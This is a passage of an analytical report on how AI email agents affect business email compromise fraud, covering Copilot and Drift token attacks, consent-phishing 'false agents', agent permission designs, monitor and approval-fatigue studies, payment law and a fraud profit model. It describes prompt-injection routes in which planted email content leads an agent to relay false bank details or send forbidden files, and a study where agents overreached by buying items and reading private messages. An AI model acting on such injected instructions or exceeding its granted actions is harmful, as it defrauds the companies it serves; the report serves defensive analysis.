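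Another of Bargury's attacks didn't require a captured account. An outsider could email false bank details, which Copilot could then give to an employee who asked for a supplier's account number. In this case the agent was misled, and the attack shows that researchers had connected assistants with payment fraud by 2024. All five attacks were proofs of concept, and there was no sign that criminals were using them widely. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury to fix the weaknesses.

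### The first account

Barracuda's team began the simulation already controlling an employee's account. Gaining that control may be the hardest part, and a criminal who had it could commit BEC without an AI assistant. The simulated fraud also depended on a second account takeover and on a finance team changing bank details because of an email.

An earlier Barracuda simulation covered the first takeover. *The Red Team Report* (2026) found that an AI-driven phishing attack using widely available tools could give an attacker control of a victim's computer in five minutes. This figure is how long a successful attack can take and doesn't indicate how many attempts fail.

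Actual crime is better evidence that many criminals could take over accounts. EvilTokens, a criminal service sold through the messaging app Telegram, helps its customers break into Microsoft 365 accounts. It tricks people into authorising the criminal's access on a genuine sign-in page, so it doesn't need their passwords. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* links the service to a campaign that affected more than 340 organisations in five countries. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens Operation Behind AI-Powered Cybercrime*, it hit 12,000 inboxes, and Microsoft seized 50 websites connected to it. These figures don't measure how much money the criminals took, but they do suggest that a criminal who lacks the skill to take over an account can buy the means.

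The victim's own assistant may matter less than it appears to, because criminals can supply their own AI. Devendorf (2026), in *EvilTokens*, reports that the EvilTokens service includes a mail program designed for BEC, which summarises stolen correspondence with one of Meta's Llama models. A company that kept assistants out of its mailboxes would prevent criminals from using those assistants, but it would still be exposed to this kind of service.

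Criminals don't seem to launch further attacks from most of the accounts they compromise. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) reports Barracuda's estimate that one in seven compromised accounts is used this way, though the figure comes from a product announcement and deserves some caution. The share may be low because reading months of someone's mail takes too long. An AI agent, whether the victim's or the criminal's, could read the mail faster and so make these attacks more common.

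### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Drift's owner, Salesloft, had connected it to customers' other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

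The thieves also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on August 9, using compromised tokens for a feature called Drift Email, according to a summary by the security company Wiz. Google published its findings on the theft on August 26 in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and widened them two days later after confirming that the email tokens had been compromised. Google revoked the tokens and disabled the connection.

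The victims had little chance to notice, because the thieves used access that the companies had granted to Drift, not a flaw in Salesforce. The law firm MWE's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that the intruders had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June. Salesloft announced a security issue on August 20, after most of the copying. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that it did not mention the stolen tokens at the time.

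ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* reports that Google judged the thieves mainly wanted to harvest credentials. The theft was apparently not a payment fraud, and no public account seems to connect the tokens with a diverted payment or with messages sent from the mailboxes. The case shows that thieves can use an agent's token to open a mailbox without its owner signing in, but it doesn't show that anyone has used one to impersonate the owner.

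The stolen data could still help with later frauds. According to MWE, some of the affected companies believe the thieves wanted customers' contact details and support records for further attacks. Larsen warned in a separate post that the thieves might have copied sensitive data before the tokens were revoked.

Taking over employees' accounts requires some work for each one, while stealing tokens in a single break-in at an agent's supplier can give an attacker access to hundreds of companies. In Herley's terms, the break-in is scalable, even if the frauds that might follow are not.

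Barracuda itself suffered a related attack in November 2026. *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the company traced the intrusion to a cloud access key it had issued to an outside AI provider. According to Barracuda's own account, *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), the intruder had access for 44 hours. A cloud key differs from a mailbox token, but in both cases a company's security depended on how well an AI supplier's access was protected.

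### False agents

In consent phishing, a criminal gets a token without stealing it by sending a person to a genuine approval screen, where the person gives a malicious app access to their data. Consent phishing is older than email agents. Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz found 19 malicious apps from early 2025 that imitated OneDrive, DocuSign, Adobe and other brands. Across three campaigns, such apps affected more than 20 organisations.

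Changing a password or signing out may not end a malicious app's access to an account. In July 2026, researchers reported a consent-phishing campaign in which the apps that victims approved could reach their mail, files and calendars. Paubox, an email security company that covered the campaign, explains that an approved app keeps working after the user signs out because it has its own permission.

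A malicious app that asks to read all of someone's mail may arouse less suspicion if it poses as an email agent than as a document-signing service, because an email agent needs that access to do its job. Datadog (2025), a monitoring software company, showed in October that an attacker could use Microsoft's agent-building tool to create one that obtained a user's access token.

The false-agent case reported in November 2026 was also research. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) examined the system that Microsoft customers use to manage agents' identities and permissions, and found that it shares many weaknesses with the older system for apps. According to Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026), a single approval could let an attacker create up to 250 agent accounts in a company's Microsoft cloud without stealing a password. An administrator's approval can grant access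 for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee's can grant access only to what that employee is allowed to reach.

*New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents this in its headline as something criminals were already doing. But Antipov reports that Proofpoint, which sells email security as Barracuda does, had tried the method only in an experiment and had no evidence of real attacks. *BluePhishing* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) also describes a demonstration. The experiment stopped far short of payment fraud, and nobody lost money. It exposed information about a company's users and groups, which could help a criminal decide whom to impersonate, but Antipov mentions no access to anyone's email.

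Even so, the opportunity may be growing. Antipov reports that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create the templates for such agents by default from November 2026.

### One request by four routes

Suppose a fraudster uses the purchasing manager's account to tell the clerk at Alder & Finch that Korpela Timber has changed banks and to ask that this month's $38,400 go to the new account. The clerk or the company's mail system could catch the fraud, or it could show up in the audit log, which records sign-ins, permissions and actions.

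| Route | What the clerk could notice | What the mail system could notice | What the audit log could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured account | Only the new account number | Nothing unusual in a genuine internal message | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device or place |
| Misled agent | The new account number, and perhaps an odd forwarded email | The outside email that misled the agent | The agent reading that email and then writing to the clerk |
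| Stolen token | Only the new account number | Nothing unusual, unless it checks which software sent the message | A familiar agent connecting from an unfamiliar place |
| False agent | Only the new account number | Nothing unusual, unless it checks which software sent the message | Someone approving a new agent, which then becomes active |

The clerk sees almost the same message every time. A criminal who has read the manager's mail can mention the right bill in the right tone. A misled agent might be less convincing, because it may forward the criminal's own email, which could show the clerk where the request came from. Seeing the source would not help the clerk if the criminal had sent that email from the sawmill's real mailbox.

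The mail system has the best chance of catching the fraud when the agent has been misled, because only that route requires a deceptive email from outside at the time of the fraud. The other routes may also have begun with a phishing email, but weeks earlier or at another company. In those cases, the request reaches the clerk as a genuine message between two colleagues.

The audit log could show which route was used, if it recorded enough detail. In one real takeover, Microsoft found that the software connected to an account changed mid-session, when a criminal took over from the user. A company that watches only for bulk downloads of mail could miss a criminal who uses the assistant to search it.

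Use of a stolen token is harder to spot, because the agent is supposed to have access and the manager never has to sign in. Logs can still help investigators afterwards. The Drift thieves deleted records of their searches to hide their activity, but other logs survived, according to thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a summary of Google's findings.

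A false agent leaves its clearest trace when it is added. HEAL Security says that connecting a new app creates two linked entries in Microsoft's log, which lead back to one user's action. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) adds that companies can monitor agents much as they monitor apps. But an administrator who finds the agent may not see everything it can do. Antipov reports that in Proofpoint's tests, Microsoft's administration tools did not show the user permissions that agents inherited from their template.

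A misled agent is probably the hardest case to detect from the log. The manager signed in from the usual device, and an approved agent used its normal permissions to write to a colleague. Each entry looks legitimate by itself, and only a record of the manager's own instructions would show that something was wrong.

These traces would prevent the $38,400 loss only if someone checked them before the payment went out. A small furniture maker is unlikely to have anyone watching its logs, so someone would more likely find the traces while investigating the loss than in time to stop it.

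The clerk could reply asking whether the request is genuine. A criminal in the manager's account could answer. In its simulation, Barracuda's team intercepted the finance team's confirmation. A criminal with a stolen token or a false agent could do the same if the token or agent had permission to read and send mail. If the criminal had only misled the manager's agent, the reply would go to the real manager, unless the agent answered it first.

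Asking the manager in person would work better, since a manager who knew nothing about the message would say so. But if the agent had also put the new account number in the manager's morning summary, the manager might confirm it in good faith. The clerk and the manager would then both trust a number that neither had checked with Korpela Timber.

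## Checks that stop a fraudulent payment

Before Alder & Finch pays into a new bank account, it needs authentication, authorisation and verification. Authentication establishes whether a message came from a particular account, authorisation whether a person or agent has the right to do something, and verification whether the request is true. Companies lose money when they treat authentication or authorisation as proof that a request is true.

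Suppose the purchasing manager's account sends the clerk a note that Korpela Timber has changed banks. The mail system confirms that the note came from the manager's account. The company's rules let the manager pass on news from suppliers and let the clerk update their records. Authentication and authorisation have both succeeded, but neither shows whether Korpela opened a new account, which only Korpela and its bank know. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes a company in the same position. The invoice, the supplier and the amount were real, the new account number came from the managing director's address, and nobody phoned to check.

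An email agent makes the first two answers less informative. A message from the manager's account may have come from the manager's software, and an agent authorized to send mail is still authorized after a criminal has misled it.

| Safeguard | Question it addresses | What it stops best | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back verification | Is the request true? | False changes of bank details | A call to a number that the criminal supplied |
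| Two-person approval | May this payment go out? | A mistake by one employee | A second approver who relies on the first |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Is this the account's owner? | Account takeover with a stolen password | Stolen tokens and false agents |
| Narrow agent permissions | May this agent do this? | Payments and messages sent by a misled agent | A false summary that a person acts on |
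| Separate reading and acting | May this email cause an action? | Planted instructions | False facts passed on as data |
| Mail screening | Does this message look suspicious? | Crude or familiar lures | A genuine invoice with one false detail |
| Separate agent logs | Who did this, the user or the agent? | Repeat frauds, and disputes over what happened | The first payment, if nobody is watching |

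### Asking the supplier

Call-back verification is the only safeguard in the table that has the clerk ask someone who knows whether the request is genuine. Because the clerk checks without using email, it works against all four routes into the purchasing manager's mailbox and against a criminal in the sawmill's mailbox. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details, but concedes that no single control would stop every variation of the attacks it found.

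A ten-minute call-back costs about $6 of a clerk's time at the average American wage. If call-backs caught every fraud, they would pay for themselves at Alder & Finch as long as at least one change of bank details in about 6,400 was fraudulent. Delay is probably the bigger drawback, since a supplier in another time zone may not answer until the next day. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how often call-backs stop BEC, so the case for them rests mainly on how the fraud works.

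The verification call has to go to a number already on file, so companies need to guard stored phone numbers as carefully as account numbers and should not let an agent update either from an email.

Banks can do a small part of the verification. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer in euros. British banks run a similar check. These checks would catch a criminal whose account is in an unrelated name, but they might not have caught Evaldas Rimasauskas, who registered a company with the supplier's name and opened accounts for it.

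Two-person approval helps only if the second person checks something that the first did not. Suppose each approver misses a quarter of frauds. If they check independently, both miss one fraud in 16, but if the second trusts the first, the pair still misses one in four. At Alder & Finch, the finance manager approved the sawmill's payment only because the clerk had signed off on it. The check takes a second employee's time, and a very small company may have nobody to ask.

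### Keeping criminals out of the account

In phishing-resistant sign-in, the user's phone, computer or security key holds a secret that works only on the website where the user registered it, so a fake sign-in page collects nothing a criminal can reuse. A one-time code gives less protection because a user can type it into a fake page. NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines do not count codes entered by hand as phishing-resistant. The company pays for the devices and for helping employees who lose them.

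This protects the purchasing manager's account if the password is stolen. It gives much less protection against the EvilTokens service, whose customers get people to authorise access on a genuine sign-in page, and none against a token stolen from an agent's supplier. Alder & Finch also cannot control how Korpela's staff sign in.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the broadest government guidance on agents so far. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1 jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying invoices.

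One of its hypothetical scenarios comes close to BEC. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. A criminal compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. A hurried company might grant any of these permissions.

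In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that an agent's privileges should drop to the sender's while it processes a message. The sawmill isn't allowed to edit Alder & Finch's supplier records, so an agent shouldn't be able to edit them while reading the sawmill's email. David C thinks models may never reliably separate instructions from data, and therefore puts more trust in ordinary software that restricts what the agent can do. David C also suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

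A company can apply the rule by splitting the agent into two parts. One reads mail but cannot act, and the other acts but never sees the mail itself. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict boundaries between them. For high-stakes actions, it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents.

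Splitting an agent into a part that reads email and a part that makes payments stops instructions in an email from controlling the paying part, but a false account number can still get through. The reading part extracts the supplier, amount and account number from the bill and passes them on. The paying part would catch the fraud only if it refused to pay any account that was not already in the supplier's record.

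*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of such defences. Using one privileged and one quarantined model adds delay and computing charges, and a developer may have to rebuild the application around the split. Training a model to resist injections avoids the delay, but it's expensive, needs repeating as attacks change, and isn't possible for a company that rents its model. Neelou and colleagues present these drawbacks as reasons to use their own framework, so they have an interest in making the alternatives look cumbersome. A single rule about bank details is probably much less of a burden, because it needs no second model.

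Permissions for individual actions can also fail to prevent a harmful combination of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may send an outside auditor the totals from some supplier invoices, but nothing else. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the report would give the auditor the full invoices, which the user has forbidden.

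In one study, researchers built a monitor that records what an agent does and traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Such a monitor could in principle detect that an account number had come from an email, but the study did not test that.

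#### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Logs are useful only if they distinguish a purchasing manager from the manager's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, logging its tool use in a form people can read, and preventing it from editing the logs. David C adds that companies should consider keeping the model's full input and output. Criminals usually need several tries, so a run of failed actions may be an early warning.

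According to the guidance, such logs grow very large and much of their content is repetitive. They may still matter after a loss, when the company has to show its bank, its insurer or a court whether a person or a program gave the instruction.

### AI as a mail filter

Language models can also look for fraud. When Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing in 2024, they also asked models to detect it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms, including some deceptive messages that had fooled people. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was.

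The absence of false alarms means little, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 95%, but with large differences between models in a comparison across languages.

| Model | Phishing detected, English | Legitimate mail flagged, English | Legitimate mail flagged, Bangla |
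|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the detection rates are very rough. The false alarm rates are better evidence, and they show a serious problem. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, even a filter with a 2.4% false alarm rate would flag about 24 legitimate emails for each phishing email that arrived. A company with foreign suppliers might get many more false alarms. Attackers who reworded their emails, planted instructions for the filter or switched language got past the models 10% to 40% of the time.

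*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) found similar rates for websites. One commercial model detected 90% of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless ones. Another detected 94% and wrongly flagged 2.9%, but it was also unsure about 22% of the harmless sites, which someone would have to review. Detecting phishing sites helps prevent password theft, but many BEC emails contain no link.

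All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But even a better model could catch the altered Korpela Timber bill only by comparing its account number with the one on file. Ordinary accounting software can do that without AI, though a model may help by reading the number off a scanned invoice.

Forcepoint's tests showed that filters looking for planted instructions miss false statements in plain view. These filters can miss instructions too. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Removing hidden text, which Barracuda also recommends, at least doesn't require guessing the wording.

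### Approving by habit

Several of these safeguards end with a person clicking "approve", but there is fairly strong evidence that people who see many such requests stop reading them.

The largest measurement of how well people catch dangerous requests from an AI agent concerns programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show how often users approve dangerous ones. To test that, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

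Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. An accounts clerk releasing $38,400 may well be more careful. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue, and both could affect a clerk who processes invoices all day.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved or rejected each action themselves let through 40.3% of the ones that overreached.

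Another group first wrote standing rules for what the agent could do. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Yan can't say exactly why, because this group saw only the requests that the agent had to make under their own rules. Still, the result is a warning for companies whose policy on agents is essentially "ask first".

People may not notice that there is anything to question. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25.0%. Such an alert also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output.

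Careless approvals can result from pressure to deliver work as well as from fatigue, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information for anyone to judge it.

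Approval requests that give people more information seem to help them reject harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 people to approve or reject 960 proposed actions. People approved 55.0% of the harmful actions when shown an ordinary request, and 24.2% when the screen restated the user's original instruction and explained what the action would lead to. That screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approvals of legitimate actions from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain chronological log with the same facts reduced harmful approvals to 32.5%. The study was too small to establish that the redesigned screen worked better than the log.

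Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the harmful actions, so approval is a weak defence on its own. It probably works better when requests are rare. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, although some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety. A company that asks for approval only when a supplier's bank details change would interrupt people a few times a month.

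The objection is also weaker against call-backs, because a clerk can't phone a supplier by reflex. Filling in a form that requires the name of the person who confirmed the change is harder to do without thinking than clicking a button. A clerk under pressure could still invent a name, but only by lying about who confirmed the change.

### Who bears the loss

If the checks fail and nobody recovers the money, the law decides who is out of pocket. Most reported BEC losses in 2025 moved by wire transfer, according to Carr (2026), in *How a 'Quick Favor' Email Can Redirect a Client’s Refund*. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires between businesses, and every state has adopted it. It allocates the loss between a company and its own bank in three steps:

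1. If the company authorised the payment order, or the law of agency binds the company to it, the company bears the loss.
2. If not, the company still bears the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on, and acted in good faith.
3. The company can shift a loss under the second step back to the bank by proving that the order was not caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who had got into its payment systems or obtained the means of passing the security procedure from a source it controlled.

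When a deceived clerk pays the wrong account, the legal analysis ends at the first step because the company authorised the order, and its reasons don't matter. The bank that received the money usually isn't liable either. Article 4A lets it rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a federal appeals court applied that rule to a BEC fraud and overturned an award of about $559,000 against the receiving institution.

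The second step gives companies a legal reason to accept their bank's safeguards. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), criminals wired $440,000 from the account of a company that had declined the bank's offer of two-person approval, and the court left the company with the loss. The 2022 amendments to the Code, which many states have adopted, add that requiring orders to come from a known email address is not by itself a security procedure, so that check alone does not settle who bears the loss.

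No court appears to have decided how Article 4A applies to a payment that an AI agent sent after a criminal misled it. If a person approved the payment, the agent's role probably makes no legal difference. If the agent had authority to pay by itself, the bank would argue that the company authorised whatever the agent sent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, supports that argument because it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

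The company's best reply would be at the third step, where it would have to persuade the court that it never authorised the order, and then that the criminal had only sent an email, without entering its systems or obtaining its credentials. The agent acted for the company, but it isn't a "person" whom the company entrusted with payments. The bank could answer that the employee who set up the agent was such a person and caused the order indirectly. The bank would probably win, but both readings fit the statute's wording. A payment made with a token stolen from an agent's supplier raises another undecided question, whether the supplier is a source that the company "controlled".

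British law gives the smallest victims more protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, small charities and businesses with low turnover and fewer than ten staff when a criminal tricks them into sending a domestic payment. The limit was £85,000 when the rules began, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. If Alder & Finch were a British business of that size and the criminal's account was in the United Kingdom, it could expect to recover the $38,400.

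A larger British company is in much the same position as an American one. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a payment its customer has authorised, and that it need not question the customer's reasons. The reimbursement rules also apply only where someone has manipulated, deceived or persuaded the customer. No court seems to have decided whether they cover a payment made because a criminal deceived the customer's software but no human being.

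Alder & Finch may also still owe Korpela Timber for the oak. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer wired about $736,000 to a criminal who had broken into the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on how far each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss. Under that approach, a court would count Korpela's poorly protected mailbox against it and the missing phone call against Alder & Finch. It is unknown how a court would weigh a company's decision to let an agent handle its invoices.

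## Whether email agents make the fraud more profitable

The law decides which victim bears a loss, but how often criminals try depends on what they expect to keep. The argument that email agents raise that amount has five premises:

1. Email agents hold context and authority that are useful for BEC, such as knowing which bills are due and being able to write in a user's name.
2. Criminals can exploit these more cheaply than they can persuade a person unaided.
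3. The effort they save was a real limit on the fraud.
4. Payment checks and the difficulty of cashing out don't cancel the gain.
5. Defenders don't gain as much from AI as criminals do.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What agents hold and what it costs to use them

Agents have access that is useful to fraudsters, since they can open mail, write to colleagues and, in some companies, update records. Ben Collier, a researcher who doubts that AI has helped criminals much, considers companies' own AI the more immediate danger. Quoted by the University of Edinburgh, he warns that poorly secured AI systems expose the companies that adopt them to attacks requiring "little effort or skill".

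But a criminal with access to the purchasing manager's mailbox at Alder & Finch can already read everything in it, so the manager's agent would only help the criminal find the Korpela Timber bill sooner. Most American businesses also had no agent in spring 2026, so the first premise did not yet apply to them.

The claim about cost conflates the attacker's AI with the victim's. Heiding and colleagues compared 34 minutes of human work with four cents of computing for the attacker's AI, and the AI in the EvilTokens service also belongs to the attacker. Most of the saving in labour therefore doesn't depend on the victim having an agent.

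The victim's agent probably affects the profit equation mainly by making an attempt more likely to succeed, and it hardly changes the cost of an attempt. It can pass a request on under a colleague's name, which raises the chance that the recipient believes it, or act where a person might have refused, which raises the chance that a payment follows.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of fake delivery fees on online marketplaces, notes that running an AI scammer costs money for computing in every conversation, including those that earn nothing. The scam is profitable only if computing is very cheap, most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or the payoff is high enough to cover the conversations that fail. BEC easily meets the last condition.

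*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists other constraints on AI-run fraud, including how realistic the false identity is and whether the criminal can deliver messages. A captured mailbox provides a real identity and a working address, but the comparison of 34 minutes with four cents leaves out the expense of capturing it.

### When half an hour of work matters

At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs $19.58, or 0.016% of the mean BEC loss reported to the FBI in 2025. A criminal who expected the first attempt to succeed would have no reason to care about saving that $19.58.

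Most attempts fail, however. The table shows how rare success can become before a criminal starts to lose money.

| Sum the criminal keeps from one success | Break-even rate with $19.58 of labour | Break-even rate with $0.04 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $123,000 (all of the mean loss) | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| $49,200 (40% of the mean loss) | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| $15,360 (40% of the Alder & Finch bill) | 1 in 780 | 1 in 384,000 |

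If one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, a criminal working by hand spends about $98,000 on labour for each success, while one using AI spends $200 on computing.

Success seems to be rare in mass campaigns. Microsoft's count of attempts and the FBI's count of complaints imply very roughly 2,600 attempts per complaint. If one attempt in 2,600 succeeded, a criminal who spent half an hour on each attempt and kept 40% of the mean loss would lose a little money.

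But nobody was spending half an hour on each of those emails. Scripts already let attackers run mass campaigns with little effort, and the returns from careful attacks on large companies always justified the labour. This is a serious objection to the idea that effort limited the fraud. On this view, AI has an important role only between those extremes, in tailored attacks on companies the size of Alder & Finch.

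Criminals may also have been limited more by a lack of skill than by a lack of time, and cheaper labour is of little use to them if they can't organise it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined how cybercriminals were adopting AI tools. The University of Strathclyde reports that the researchers analysed 100 million posts from underground communities and concluded that many criminals lack the specialist skills, time or resources to turn the tools into new capabilities.

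Fraud may be a partial exception. According to the same summary, criminals had the most success using AI to hide patterns that defenders look for and to run social media bots for harassment and fraud. Forum posts are also an imperfect guide to BEC, because a group with a profitable method has good reason not to discuss it.

### How much checks and cash-out take back

Call-back verification can stop a fraud whether the criminal spent half an hour or a few cents on it. But the less an attempt costs, the stricter the checks have to be before criminals give up.

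In the invented example that introduced the profit equation, the criminal's income is $30.72 per attempt. If an attempt costs $20, checks that stop 35% of the payments make the campaign lose money. If it costs $5, they have to stop 84%, and if it costs four cents, 99.9%. At the lower costs, verification would still save Alder & Finch its $38,400 but would be much less likely to discourage the next attempt.

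Insurers give companies another reason to verify changes of bank details. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) reports that some policies require employees to confirm such changes through a separate call or email, and that a company that fails to do so may jeopardise its cover. Only the call would work against a criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox.

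The difficulty of cashing out probably reduces the gain from email agents more than verification does, because a shortage of money mules limits how many payments a criminal can collect. The shortage limits the size of those payments much less, and mailbox access helps a criminal find larger ones. The shortage may also be easing, as INTERPOL (2026) finds that criminal networks increasingly work with specialised money-laundering groups.

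### Who gains more from AI

Heiding and colleagues believe that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders, but their economic model covers only what attackers earn, so it doesn't test that comparison. The insurer Chubb says AI has helped reduce the frequency of cyber claims by improving detection, but has also made attacks faster and more sophisticated.

Defenders can also use agents to waste criminals' resources. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest in which defenders' agents pose as victims or accomplices to gather intelligence, while scammers use their own agents to screen out the impostors. Over repeated encounters, scammers use up mule accounts and defenders use up email identities. Defenders should have the advantage, because an email identity is presumably easier to replace than a bank account. The method suits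 consumer scams better than BEC, though, because a BEC criminal can choose a real company and look up its staff.

Comparing attackers' AI with defenders' AI also leaves out defences that don't use AI. A clerk who phones the sawmill can stop a fraudulent request as easily when AI wrote it as when a person did. Defenders can therefore keep up with attackers who have better technology, provided they make the call. The fifth premise is strongest for companies that rely on filters or on employees' ability to recognise a suspicious email.

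### An estimate of the effect

No published estimate seems to isolate how email agents affect BEC profits. The figures below are an original calculation using the profit equation, **profit = N × (b × p × S × k − c)**. They illustrate how the terms interact and don't predict criminals' actual earnings.

| Input | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, companies attempted | 1,000 | Assumed |
| b, chance that the recipient believes the message | 5% | Assumed, close to measured click rates for generic emails |
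| p, chance that a believer pays | 4% | Assumed, with no measurement to compare it with |
| S, sum taken | $38,400 | Assumed, about a third of the mean reported loss |
| k, share kept | 40% | Assumed, at the low end of what FBI freezing figures suggest |
| c, cost of an attempt | $20 | Calculated from researchers' time on four targets and the average US wage |

These inputs give a profit of $10,720. The next table changes one feature at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

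| What changes | Range | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attempts | $5 down to $0.04 each | $25,720 to $30,680 |
| More accounts handled in the same working hours | 2 to 10 times as many | $41,440 to $287,200 |
| Greater credibility from a real mailbox | b of 5% to 20% | $10,720 to $102,880 |
| Agents that pay without a person, at 1 company in 100 | The email works on 5% to 50% of them | $18,100 to $87,200 |
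| Stronger verification | Stops 25% to 90% of payments | $3,040 to a loss of $16,928 |

Handling more accounts has the largest effect because it multiplies income while total labour costs stay at $20,000. Cash-out also limits this gain more directly than the others. At ten times the volume, the criminal would have 20 payments to collect. If the mules could handle only ten, the profit would be $133,600, still more than 12 times the starting profit.

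Verification can offset that growth. If call-backs stopped 90% of payments, the criminal would have to handle ten times as many companies in the same hours to earn the original $10,720.

The range for a real mailbox is based on click rates in the university experiments, where the advantage of an internal address depended heavily on the request. The row also assumes the mailbox costs nothing. Even at the top of the range, the advantage disappears if capturing each mailbox costs $92 more than writing from outside.

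The row for agents that pay without supervision is the most speculative. Its range is based loosely on the laboratory attacks on email agents, which didn't involve payments, and no survey seems to measure how many companies let an agent pay suppliers unsupervised. The profit would be between $11,500 and $18,400 if one company in 1,000 did, and about $393,000 if one in 20 did and the email worked half the time.

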